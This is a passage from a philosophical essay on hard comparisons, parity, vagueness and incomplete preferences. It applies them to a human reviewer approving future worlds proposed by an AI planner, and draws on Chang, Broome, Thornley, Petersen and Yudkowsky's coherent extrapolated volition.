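Rabinowicz can say that the student's preferences are circular. The student prefers staying to the safe route, the dangerous route to staying, and the safe route to the dangerous one. Each preference is permissible, but nobody may hold all three. Broome asks why nobody may. The usual argument is that people with circular preferences will accept a series of swaps that leaves them worse off, but that is the result we were trying to explain.

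Rabinowicz also argues independently that preferences can't be circular, because to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more, and "more" can't go in a circle. Broome replies that, if so, the student never held the three preferences at once. Either he acted against a preference by accident, or he changed his mind overnight, and people may change their minds after reflection. Broome allows that someone may find a better explanation of why circular preferences are wrong.

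So vagueness explains most clearly why the student goes wrong, if he does. Elson also thinks hard comparisons are vague, but he writes that he, like everyone else, lacks a convincing theory of such sequences. He says vagueness gives philosophers a framework for studying the puzzle but no decisive advantage in solving it.

### Chang defends changing one's mind

Chang thinks the student may have done nothing wrong, and that vagueness is a bad explanation because it implies he did. In her own example, a person turns down a career in investment banking for one in interior design, then gives up design for the same banking job without its year-end bonus. She calls the loss "normative leakage" and thinks it is permissible in hard choices.

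To explain why, she imagines Easy World, where everyone can see at once which of any two options is better or that they are equally good. Values there would determine every choice, including when to toss a coin. In Challenging World the answers are hard to find, but they always exist, and people still only have to discover and follow them. Chang thinks our world differs from both because hard choices leave room for people to decide what their lives will be about, and she sees nothing for the designer to regret. People can try one direction and then another, even if they lose something by it.

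This is an appealing description of a life. A person who leaves design for a slightly worse banking job may have learned something about herself, or may want a change. But a series of such changes can add up to a large loss. Suppose the reviewer starts with the scattered world and swaps it for a linked world that scores 0.2 points lower than the original linked world on both closeness and freedom. She then swaps that for a scattered world 0.2 points lower than the original scattered world, then for a linked world 0.4 points lower than the original linked one, and so on. After twenty swaps she has a scattered world that is two points worse on both scores than the one she started with, although the two worlds in each swap were on a par.

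Chang says that too much leakage would undermine rational agency, and she limits it by requiring that the options really be on a par. That requirement limits each swap but not the total, so she would need a further rule, perhaps the one she proposed in 2005, that a person's earlier choices restrict later ones. But she would then have to say which changes of direction are still free and which are mistakes, and that is close to Broome's question about the student.

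Broome's argument has the opposite weakness, since it implies that every such change of mind involves a mistake, however good the reasons for it. He softens this by dividing the fault between the two choices, but as Chang replies, some fault always remains.

### What a stipulation leaves open

Chang's other objection builds on her claim that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation. But if someone who cannot rank banking and design stipulates that banking is better, the question of how the two careers compare is still open. Chang calls what remains unresolved the "resolutional remainder".

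She argues that it doesn't come from anxiety about an important choice. A primary school teacher may be unable to say which of two very different finger paintings, Timmy's or Tommy's, is more beautiful. Hardly anything depends on the answer, but simply declaring that Timmy's is more beautiful doesn't settle how beautiful the paintings are. The teacher could have a good reason to favour Timmy, such as that Tommy won a prize last week, but that reason isn't about the paintings.

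The remainder also doesn't arise just because the question is about value. Excrement smells disgusting, and adding one drop of Chanel No. 5 won't change that, but adding enough drops will. The point where the mixture stops being disgusting is vague and evaluative, yet Chang thinks we can draw the line wherever we like.

Elson responds to the earlier form of the argument, in which Jack and Jill disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. He argues that if both accept that neither artist was more creative, they have nothing left to dispute. Anyone who thinks Mozart's creativity is a reason to put him in the "more creative" pile must think he was more creative.

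He also compares two versions of a case in which admissions officers must fill the last place at a university. One applicant has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done more hours of volunteering. In the first version, the officers must admit the better candidate, and the comparison is hard. In the second, an instruction sheet tells them to admit the applicant with higher scores unless he has done "substantially fewer" hours, and it is vague whether he has. Elson sees no difference in how the officers may proceed, because in both versions their instructions don't settle whom to admit and they have to choose arbitrarily.

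His example shows that officers may *act* the same way in both cases. Chang's newer argument is about whether the stipulation answers the question, and here the cases do seem different. Once someone has defined "substantially fewer" as ten hours, no one needs to ask what the phrase meant. But if officers turn down an applicant after merely declaring his rival better, he can still ask whether she is.

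However, stipulating a meaning may also leave a question unsettled when a word is plainly vague, as the case of "consent" showed. That a question stays unsettled is therefore poor evidence of parity in particular. Chang replies that if making a word more precise doesn't help answer the question, the word's vagueness wasn't what made the question difficult. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the problem is only about words. It is a weaker challenge to someone like Sud, who thinks "wrong" is vague but that its meaning depends on its role in deciding whom to blame, because that person never expected a definition to settle the matter.

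### Vagueness without the collapsing principle

Elson thinks Broome made the case for vagueness look weaker than it is by resting it on a false principle. Elson's own case starts from vagueness that everyone accepts. Whether one man is balder than another depends on the number, thickness and distribution of their hairs. If Hank loses fifty hairs, there is no exact amount by which the others must thicken to leave him precisely as bald as before. The "exchange rate" between number and thickness is vague, so some comparisons of baldness have no definite answer.

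Value words are vague in the same way. Suppose a rich man, a poor man and a merchant each give £5 a month to charity, which is stingy for the rich man but not for the poor one. If the merchant is borderline rich, he must be borderline stingy. Likewise, nobody can say exactly whether it is more cowardly to run from one man with a shotgun or from a dozen unarmed men.

Elson then applies this to a choice of holidays, and the results match the patterns we find in hard comparisons. Katie, who lives in Sweden, can see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, or take a cheaper, duller trip to a beach in Florida. If the exchange rate between adventure and money is vague, it may be indeterminate which holiday is better for her. If Churchill cost only five kronor more than Florida, it would be better for her at every reasonable rate. Exact ties should be rare, because the exchange rate and both holidays'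 merits would have to be precise and balance exactly.

So vagueness is present anyway, and it produces something very like incomparability or parity. Elson argues that people who believe in a further relation should therefore give a reason for adding it. He acknowledges that this shifts the burden of proof to them but doesn't refute them. Dorr and colleagues go further, since on their account the logic of comparative words rules out hard incommensurateness.

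Chang replies that uncertainty about exchange rates is not necessarily vagueness. People who weigh liberty against equality differently are arguing for different theories of justice, not just proposing different ways to sharpen the word "justice". This seems right about many disagreements, including the one between a reviewer who stresses closeness and another who stresses freedom. But two people can disagree in this way even if one of them has the correct theory, so their disagreement supports parity only if neither does.

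### Having both

Broome's original argument implied that vagueness rules out hard incommensurateness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, denies this and describes a model that contains both. He starts with the set of preferences that reason permits and lets its boundary be vague, so that for some preferences it is indeterminate whether reason permits them.

The scored worlds can illustrate his model. Suppose any weight on closeness from about 0.4 to 0.7 is permissible, but it is vague whether weights as low as 0.38 are too. On both sharpenings of "permissible", some permissible weights favour the original linked world and others favour the scattered world, so the two are definitely on a par. Now suppose both of the linked world's scores rise by 1.5 points. At a weight of 0.4, it scores 6.5 to the scattered world's 6.4, and its lead grows at every higher weight. At 0.38,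 it scores 6.4 to the scattered world's 6.48. If 0.4 is the lowest permissible weight, the linked world is now better, but if 0.38 is permissible, the worlds are still on a par. It is therefore indeterminate whether the linked world is better than the scattered one or on a par with it.

The scattered world is definitely not better than the linked world, so the collapsing principle would imply that the linked world is definitely better. Rabinowicz rejects the principle, partly because of an example from Carlson. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly counts, but Alf is the better speaker, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts. Alf is then definitely not worse than Beth, and it is indeterminate whether he is better. Rabinowicz also points out that even if Broome's argument worked, it would rule out only cases in which two things are *definitely*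 incommensurate. It could still be indeterminate whether two things are incommensurate.

Rabinowicz's model proves that believing in both vagueness and parity is consistent, but not that both exist. Elson would say that vagueness alone explains the same cases more simply. That is a good reason to try vagueness first, but not to insist on it where people seem to have equally good reasons for opposite preferences. The model also allows parity to have vague boundaries, which is a reply to anyone who rejects parity because it seems to require an exact salary or improvement at which it begins.

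### What the reviewer may define, and which way she may lean

Suppose a public body defines "a better future" by putting equal weight on closeness and freedom. The scattered world then beats the original linked world by 6.0 to 5.5. If "better" is merely vague and 0.5 is an admissible weight, this definition contradicts no fact. The reviewer may say that the scattered world is better under the official definition, as long as she doesn't present this as a discovery. If the two worlds are on a par, it is false that the scattered world is better, and the definition only gives the word a new meaning. She may still use equal weights as a rule for deciding, but she has to defend the rule on grounds such as fairness, not by claiming that it picks out the better world.

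The views also disagree about how wrong a choice can be. With a full point added to both scores, the linked world wins on about 85% of the range. On Broome's view, choosing the scattered world is then not definitely wrong, but it is closer to being wrong than it was before the improvement. On Chang's view, the worlds are still on a par, and choosing the scattered world is no mistake at all. Hájek and Rabinowicz would call the linked world almost better but still permit a reviewer to prefer the scattered one.

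On Broome's gradation, approving the improved linked world over the scattered world is more defensible than approving the original linked world over it, however we count the weights, because every weight that favours the original also favours the improved version. The gradation helps the reviewer less with the original pair, since the original linked world is better at some weights and the scattered world is better at others. To conclude that she should lean towards the scattered world because it is better on 52% of the range, she would have to assume that equal stretches of the range count equally, and the vagueness of "better" gives her no reason to assume this.

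## How each kind affects human review

A reviewer who cannot rank the linked and scattered worlds still has to approve or reject what the planner proposes. What can go wrong depends on why she cannot rank them.

If the reviewer is ignorant, her verdict depends on what she hears. In the scored example, a reviewer who thought every weight in the range equally likely put the scattered world ahead by only 0.05 points. One favourable report that raises the linked world's closeness score from 8 to 8.1 adds 0.055 to its expected total and reverses her verdict. Even if the report is true, if nobody looked as hard for good news about the scattered world, she has approved the linked world because of where people looked.

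When a word is vague, the reviewer's verdict depends on how it is defined. The scattered world ranked higher under the strict definition of consent and the linked world ranked higher under the lenient one, so whoever writes the definition effectively chooses the world. The reviewer can protect herself by settling her definitions before any proposals arrive, but only for words whose unclear cases she can foresee. She would be unlikely to define consent between linked minds before someone proposed linking them.

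If two future worlds are incomparable or on a par, a reviewer can know every fact and define every word and still be unable to rank them. Her verdict then depends on her rule for approving proposals, and on which proposals she receives and in what order.

### Two rules for approving a future

Andersson and Herlitz point out that advice to choose the best option, or the one with the most reason behind it, gives no guidance when no option is at least as good as all the others. The reviewer could follow a cautious rule and approve only what is at least as good as the present, or a permissive rule and approve whatever is not worse than the present. The permissive rule applies Sen's maximisation to one proposal at a time. Under either rule, she accepts clear improvements and exact ties and rejects clear declines. The rules differ only over hard comparisons, which she always rejects under the cautious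 rule and always accepts under the permissive one.

Suppose every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is permissible, so one world is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high at all of these weights. Suppose the present scores 5 for closeness and 5 for freedom, written (5, 5). Its total is then 5 at every weight. The linked and scattered worlds both total at least 5 at every permissible weight, so the cautious rule would allow either to replace the present.

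If the planner proposes the linked world first, the cautious reviewer approves it, and it becomes the present. When the planner then proposes the scattered world, she rejects it because it scores lower than the linked world at a weight of 0.7. If the planner proposes the scattered world first, she approves it and then rejects the linked world. A permissive reviewer approves both proposals in either order, so people end up in whichever world the planner proposed last.

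The cautious rule prevents decline, since no approval can lower the total at any weight. But it can block improvements that take two steps. Suppose people in the linked world can get the better health service only by removing the link and living in the scattered world for a generation. The cautious reviewer refuses the first step, so nobody reaches the improved linked world, although it is better than the one they have. She could approve the plan as a whole, but then she must not apply the rule again halfway through. The improved linked world is not better than the scattered one, so she would refuse the second step and leave people in the scattered world.

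She also has to decide whether to compare the plan with the world as it is now or with where the world is heading without the plan. A report on where it is heading, like the one in davidad's design, can change the verdict. Suppose the plan leads to a world that scores (9, 1) and today's world scores (5, 5). The two are hard to compare, because the first totals between 4.2 and 6.6 depending on the weights, while the second always totals 5. But if refusing the plan means sliding to (4, 4), the plan is better at every weight.

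### A chain of approvals

A more serious problem with the permissive rule is that it can approve two changes that together leave people worse off on both scores. Suppose people live in the linked world, at (8, 3), and the planner proposes loosening the link, which would move them to (3, 7). At a weight of 0.4 this is an improvement, so the new world is not worse, and the reviewer approves it. The planner then proposes tightening the link again in a cruder form, which would move them to (6, 1). The reviewer approves this too, because it is an improvement at a weight of 0.7.

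| World | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.55 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked world (8, 3) | 5.0 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| Loosened link (3, 7) | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Crude link (6, 1) | 3.0 | 3.75 | 4.5 |

Closeness and freedom have both fallen by 2, so the total has also fallen by 2 at every weight. The reviewer would have rejected the crude link at once if the planner had proposed it while people still had the original. Another round leads to (1, 5) and then to (4, −1), and the rule doesn't limit the number of rounds. The scores soon drop below zero, but zero has no special meaning because the scale is invented.

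Sartre's student, who stayed with his mother and then left by a worse route, suffered one such loss. A public body could suffer many without any member being inconsistent. If a majority that cares most about freedom approves the loosened link, and a later majority that cares most about closeness approves the crude link, every member has voted for what she thought was an improvement.

The move to the loosened link is an improvement only at weights below 4/9 (about 0.44), and the move to the crude link only at weights above 2/3, so no single weight favours both steps in the chain. A reviewer who treats the range as ignorance and averages over it uses a weight of 0.55 and refuses both moves. If "better" is vague and she keeps to one sharpening, she refuses at least one. She is at risk in these cases only if she changes the sharpening between approvals, or if she approves whatever she doesn't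 *know* to be worse.

### Remembering what was given up

Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, because gaps in their preferences would lead them into losses like this one. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, rejects this argument. It discusses the two-step version of the chain from Chang's work and proposes a simple rule for avoiding the loss, which is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down.

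The reviewer gave up the linked world when she approved the loosened link. The crude link is worse than the linked world, so she must now refuse the crude link and keep the loosened one. This doesn't go against any ranking, because the crude link is not better than the loosened one. To stop longer chains, she has to compare each proposal with every world that people have had or that she has turned down, and her successors have to use the same record of those worlds.

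Thornley shows that the remedy never forces a reviewer to take the worse of two options, provided that "worse" is transitive, she knows all the offers in advance and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has given up world A and must now choose between B and C. The remedy forbids B because it is worse than A, which leaves only C, and C is worse than B. Then C is also worse than A, so giving up A could only lead to something worse, and a reviewer who foresaw this would have kept A.

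A reviewer of unprecedented futures will often not know which options she will be offered later. She might approve the loosened link, learn that it cannot last, and find that only (6, 1) and (5, 0) remain. The remedy forbids both because both are worse than the linked world she gave up. The remedy therefore needs an exception for cases where every remaining option is worse than something she gave up.

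Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) objects that an option one has turned down should not affect later choices. When the reviewer compares the loosened link with the crude one, the original linked world is no longer available. Another reviewer, facing the same two worlds without that history, could approve the crude link. This is a good objection if the remedy is meant to determine which world is better. It is weaker against a rule for public decisions, where people have reason to object if a series of approvals leaves them worse off in every respect.

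Gustafsson instead locates the mistake in the first step. The reviewer should refuse to give up the linked world if doing so could lead to a worse version of it and cannot lead to anything better. But he also shows how this precaution can go wrong. Suppose she has the linked world at (8, 3) and knows that she will receive up to four offers in turn, each ending the series if she accepts it:

1. A slightly worse linked world at (7.9, 2.9).
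2. An even worse one at (7.8, 2.8).
3. The scattered world at (4, 8).
4. A slightly worse scattered world at (3.9, 7.9).

She reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer she might choose either world, so at the third she would take the better scattered world while she can. At the second she would then be choosing between (7.8, 2.8) and (4, 8), and might take either. Refusing the first offer could leave her with (7.8, 2.8), and could not lead to anything better than (7.9, 2.9). So she accepts the first offer, although she could have kept the original linked world by refusing all four.

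Remembering past options also restricts later choices. A reviewer who has turned down the improved linked world for the scattered world must now refuse the original linked world, though she could otherwise have accepted it. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the term trammelling for this effect, in which an earlier choice that could have gone either way determines a later one. The paper proves that a similar choice rule avoids foreseeable losses and that trammelling has limits even when new options appear unexpectedly. If options fall into groups that are comparable only within each group, at least one option per group always remains open to free choice.

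That guarantee requires comparability to be transitive, and Ann and Ben's situations showed that it need not be. A commenter on Petersen's post also objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. This may be acceptable for a reviewer, since she lacked consistency, but her first few approvals could then determine much more than anyone intended.

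The remedy also allows some losses. Suppose people have lived in both the linked and the scattered worlds, and the planner proposes a world at (5.3, 5.3). It scores higher than the linked world at a weight of 0.4 and higher than the scattered world at 0.7, so it isn't worse than either, and the remedy allows it. But at every weight, one of the earlier worlds scores at least 5.77, so going back to one of them would be better whichever permissible weight is used. The reviewer could exclude such cases by requiring a single weight at which the new world does at least as well as everything on her record. But she would then be using her past approvals to narrow the weights, which makes trammelling worse.

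Under all these remedies, a reviewer may not approve an option merely because nothing available is better. Bradley reaches a similar view in *Pick the sugar* by considering a series of choices between a scuba holiday and a safari. He argues that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, but that what they may choose depends on what they prefer in a subtler way than philosophers usually assume.

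### Two boxes and a small bonus

Planners can usually give only the chances that a plan will lead to one world or another. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) asks how people should choose between gambles when they cannot rank the prizes. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents the puzzle with two closed boxes. A fair coin has decided which box holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. You have no preference between the holidays, even if either one comes with an extra $20. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box, and the puzzle is whether you have to choose it.

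One answer is yes, because both boxes give you the same chances of the same holidays and only one adds $20. Hare cautiously accepts this answer. The other answer is no, because you already know that, whichever way the coin fell, you don't prefer the holiday and $20 in one box to the holiday in the other.

The planner might offer two plans like these boxes. Each has an even chance of leading to the linked world or the scattered world, but if one would lead to the linked world, the other would lead to the scattered one. One plan also includes a health service that adds 0.2 to both scores. Its average total ranges from 5.9 to 6.05, against 5.7 to 5.85 for the other plan, and is 0.2 higher at every weight. But whichever world results, the reviewer won't be able to call it better than the one the other plan would have produced.

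If she is only ignorant of the correct weight, she should take the health service, since it raises the expected total whatever the weight is. If "better" is vague, the same is true on every way of making it precise. So the puzzle arises only if the worlds are incomparable or on a par.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends a constraint that the usual decision theories for parity violate. According to Doody, Schoenfield worries that a theory requiring you to take the bonus demands more than the pursuit of value, and value is what we actually care about. A related argument is that you wouldn't prefer the box with the bonus if you knew what was in each box, so you don't have to prefer it now.

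Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that we can't always copy the attitudes of our informed selves. If one ticket wins a bonus on heads and another wins the same bonus on tails, your informed self, who knows how the coin landed, will prefer one ticket, but you should be indifferent before the toss. They also describe a choice between becoming a lawyer, which pays more, and a poet, which is more fulfilling. Suppose two gambles give the same chances of each career, but one adds a dollar to the salary either way. The gambles are equal in fulfilment, and the one with the extra dollar is better in pay. Someone who cares about both has a reason to choose it, even if she can't rank the careers.

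Their direct argument uses an apple, an orange and poison. Everyone can rank either fruit above poison, so if two events are equally likely, it shouldn't matter which brings the fruit and which brings the poison. The next step uses four gambles on three equally likely events.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| B | Poison | Orange | Apple |
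| C | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| D | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only in where a fruit and poison swap places, so you should be indifferent between neighbours. If indifference is transitive, you should also be indifferent between A and D. Both give poison in event 3, so that event can't matter to the choice between them. In the remaining events, A and D give an apple and an orange in opposite orders. So it shouldn't matter which event brings which fruit, even if you can't compare apples with oranges. By the same reasoning, the two boxes are equally attractive before anyone adds the $20, and the money makes the larger box preferable.

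Doody shows that this answer has an awkward result. Suppose you can pay $2.50 to be sure of the larger box with its $20, or roll a die. On a one you get the other box, and on any other number you get the larger box for free. Paying gives you a sure bonus of $17.50, while rolling gives an average of about $16.67, so someone who looks only at the chances and prizes must pay. But rolling never gives you a result you like less than the one from paying, and five times in six it gives you a better one. Doody derives this conflict from less disputed principles than the ones in Hare's puzzle, and concludes that no decision theory can satisfy them all.

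Paying still seems reasonable. If you roll a one, you get the other holiday and $17.50 less. You can't rank the holidays, so you can't call that result worse, but the missing money is still a loss. For the same reason, the reviewer should choose the plan with the health service.

### When the cautious rule approves a gamble

A reviewer who accepts this way of valuing gambles may find the cautious rule less cautious than it seemed. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes the dominant approach, which, like Aumann's model, uses a set of utility functions. Under this approach, someone who cannot rank certain trades between apples and oranges might still prefer a lottery that yields, on average, one more of each.

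Suppose the present scores (5, 5) on closeness and freedom, and the planner proposes a gamble with an even chance of leading to (10, 1) or (1, 10). Both outcomes are hard to compare with the present, so the cautious rule would reject either one if it were certain. But the gamble averages 5.5 on both scores, so its expected total is 5.5 however the two are weighted, against 5 for the present. The cautious reviewer therefore approves the gamble, knowing that neither possible outcome is better than the present.

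Francis and Gustafsson accept preferences with this structure. In their example, a person prefers a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday to an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, though she may not prefer it to either of those packages. The gamble is worse on average in both pay and holiday. They assume she values money and holiday linearly, so each extra day is worth as much as the last. That is a bold assumption for futures, because losing the last of people's freedom may be far worse than losing the same amount when they have plenty. Before approving the gamble, the reviewer should look at the two extreme worlds as well as their average.

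### Which kind is most dangerous

Ignorance is the greatest threat when the reviewer makes a single decision that nobody can reverse. If the linked and scattered worlds are on a par or incomparable, choosing either one doesn't deprive people of a better world. But if she doesn't know the correct weight, she could lose up to 1.4 points by choosing wrongly, and possibly far more if the linked world turns out in a way nobody has listed. The danger is greatest when all her information comes from the planner, because she has no independent way to discover an error.

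Incomparability and parity become more dangerous over a long series of decisions if the reviewer uses the permissive rule and keeps no record. One round of the chain lowers the score by 2 points at every weight, which is more than the worst possible mistake between the linked and scattered worlds. An auditor would find nothing wrong with any single approval, and would see the loss only by comparing the latest world with earlier ones. Keeping a record of past options prevents this loss with fairly little effort, but no approval rule can supply a missing fact.

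Vagueness is most dangerous when people write the definitions after seeing the proposals, or change them from one proposal to the next. The reviewer can reduce this risk by keeping her definitions fixed and checking whether her verdict would hold under other reasonable definitions. If it wouldn't, people can at least see that the verdict depended on her choice of definitions, and argue about that choice.

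Ignorance is the most serious threat to human review, partly because the reviewer can mistake it for the other kinds. A reviewer who mistakes parity for ignorance will spend time looking for an answer that doesn't exist, which does harm mainly when the present is getting worse. But if she mistakes ignorance for parity, she will stop looking, and under the permissive rule she may approve a world that another month of research would have shown to be worse.

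## What full information could and could not settle

More research will help the reviewer only if she still has something relevant to learn. Suppose she knew everything about the linked and scattered worlds, including what it is like to live in each. She might still be unable to rank them. Philosophers have considered a similar case, in which one person chooses between possible lives, and many doubt that complete knowledge would lead that person to a single answer.

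### The better-informed self

People sometimes want what is bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Full-information theories deal with such cases by identifying what is good for a person with what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes in reasoning.

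This simple version needs a correction. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows the time, so she has no wish to look it up. In 1986 Peter Railton therefore proposed that a person's good is what her informed self would want her to want in her actual situation. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal adviser.

The reviewer is judging what is good for humanity, not for herself, but she can still ask what her ideal adviser would tell her to approve. If the adviser would clearly prefer one world, that suggests, but may not prove, that the comparison was hard only because the reviewer knew too little.

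### Living two lives and comparing them

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), co-written by the LessWrong user crazy88, explains that his argument assumes that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can make that person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent thirty years in the linked world might be terrified by a night alone in her own head, which someone from the scattered world would just find quiet.

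To give each life a fair trial, the adviser would have to forget it before starting the next, then recover all her memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser might no longer be able to judge it properly. The process might also drive her mad. Even if it didn't, her views would keep changing, so she might give conflicting advice at different times. She might also be so used to her greater powers that she thought her ordinary self would be better off dead.

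Connie Rosati doubts that such an adviser is possible. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, contrasts choosing an ice cream flavour with choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but you would have to be sensitive to fully appreciate the first life and insensitive to fully appreciate the second. An adviser who could become either kind of person would have no settled personality of her own on which to base a preference. The linked and scattered worlds pose the same problem, since each would shape the person judging it.

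The order in which the adviser learns about the worlds could also decide her verdict. Suppose the planner simulates 1,000 informed versions of the reviewer. Half live in the linked world first and then the scattered one, and the other half do the reverse. If 90% of each group prefer the world they lived in first, each world gets 500 votes. All 1,000 have lived in both worlds, so telling them more about either one may not break the tie. The planner can't find a neutral order, because one world has to come first.

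### Can the ideal adviser be rescued?

Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests defining full information as everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This keeps the adviser recognisably human, but it helps the reviewer less, because if the reviewer cannot know what shared feeling is like without becoming a different sort of person, her adviser may not know either.

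Rosati's other objection is that the adviser's advice may have no authority. A person who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis defending full-information theories, replies that a person's ideals are among the things that move her. If she already wishes she were more empathetic, the advice connects with something she cares about. This is a good reply for people who have that wish, but a reviewer who has never wanted to be linked, and doesn't want to want it, could still reasonably ignore an adviser who loves being linked.

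A more practical defence replaces the single adviser with a parliament, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested and that crazy88 and their co-author apply to one person. The planner would simulate many versions of her, starting at different times and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and the voting rules combine the members' conflicting views. The two writers think this may be adequate for finding out roughly what a person values, even if it fails as a definition of what is good for her. They concede that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that if most possible lives drove people mad, a randomly chosen parliament would be mad too.

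The 1,000 informed reviewers would split evenly in a simple vote. They might negotiate a compromise, such as a link that people can switch off at night, which might be better than either original world. But they would not have discovered which original world was better.

### Humanity's informed wishes

The best-known proposal to use informed wishes to guide an AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agreed.

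He names three ways in which such an extrapolation can fail to give a usable answer, and admits that the categories are makeshift.

*Spread* means that the AI cannot predict a person's informed wish. She might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because the outcome is random, because it depends on something unknown, or because it is too hard to compute. The last two cases are ordinary ignorance. But Yudkowsky adds that some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions people haven't made yet, and that the AI should then leave the options open. This kind of spread is closer to parity as Chang describes it, since people may commit themselves either way. Incomparable options would produce the same spread, so measuring it wouldn't show whether the options were on a par or incomparable.

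*Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she had one but would complain if she didn't. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives a more serious example, in which you know that you will wish you were single if you marry and wish you were married if you don't. People in the linked world might likewise long for privacy while people in the scattered world long for closeness. Muddle most resembles incomparability, because no standpoint gives a stable ranking. But the resemblance is loose, since one world could still be better even if its people wished they lived in the other.

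*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the informed wish to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a wish at a short distance but could not understand one at a long distance. Distance is a kind of ignorance, because the informed wish may be definite even if she can't understand it.

None of the three closely matches vagueness. Even if the AI predicted everyone's informed wishes exactly, it might still be unclear whether people in the linked world consent.

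Yudkowsky says that when spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess. He also wants the AI to require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, an 80% chance that our distant, incomprehensible selves would value cheesecake enormously may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes.

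This is sensible advice for the reviewer, who should take an informed warning about the linked world more seriously than informed praise for it. It tells her what to do when she can't trust a verdict, but it doesn't rank the worlds. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly advises an AI to leave alone matters on which informed wishes disagree, such as pizza toppings. That works for pizza because people can choose their own toppings. But if the AI leaves the choice of a world alone, everyone keeps the present one, and some may have good reasons to object.

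### No neutral way to improve a person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been sympathetic to the view that a person's values are whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he raises a problem with it that better predictions wouldn't solve. There are many ways to idealise someone, and they may produce selves with different values. Brainwashing can also change a person's values, so we need some way to tell improvements from damage. Carlsmith considers three ways to do this and finds problems with all of them.

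One procedure that doesn't consult the person's own attitudes is to give her full information, but a being that knew everything would be more like a god than like her. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe says that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms the ordinary Joe understands. The ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Information also doesn't settle how much weight to give simple principles over strong intuitions, or whether to trust calm judgments over emotional ones.

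We could instead use the procedure the person now prefers. But she may have conflicting views about how she would like to change, and this method gives her no way to discover that her present view is mistaken. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. Similarly, the reviewer has to decide whether her ideal self has lived in the linked world for years.

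The remaining option is to use the procedure that her idealised self would choose, but this is circular. Almost any procedure could pass this test, because even a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Someone who believes in a true ranking of futures can answer that the best procedure is whichever one finds it. The philosopher David Enoch compares this to checking a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. This answer gives the reviewer a good reason to want an informed judge, but she still has no independent way to test whether a judge has the ranking right.

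Even a parliament's rules are not neutral, because the result depends on where the bargaining starts. In Bostrom's original version, members bargain knowing that each of them has some chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky explains the problem with this in a 2023 note on the Arbital page, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of members truly want to harm everyone else, and the harm would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the others, the gamble is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give up the good future in return for a promise of no harm, so a tiny minority could take everything.

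Carlsmith sees some use in imagining informed selves. None of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. When they disagree, he thinks that he must choose which to trust and that this choice partly creates his values. The reviewer can similarly rule out a future that every plausible informed version of her rejects. Her difficulty with the linked and scattered worlds may be that some plausible versions favour one and some favour the other.

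### Asking God whether a woman is tall

Philosophers of vagueness also imagine a fully informed judge. In one example, someone asks God of each woman in a row, in turn, whether she is tall. The first woman is two metres tall, the last is one metre, and each is very slightly shorter than the one before. Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, asks what an all-knowing speaker should say if vagueness comes from unsettled language.

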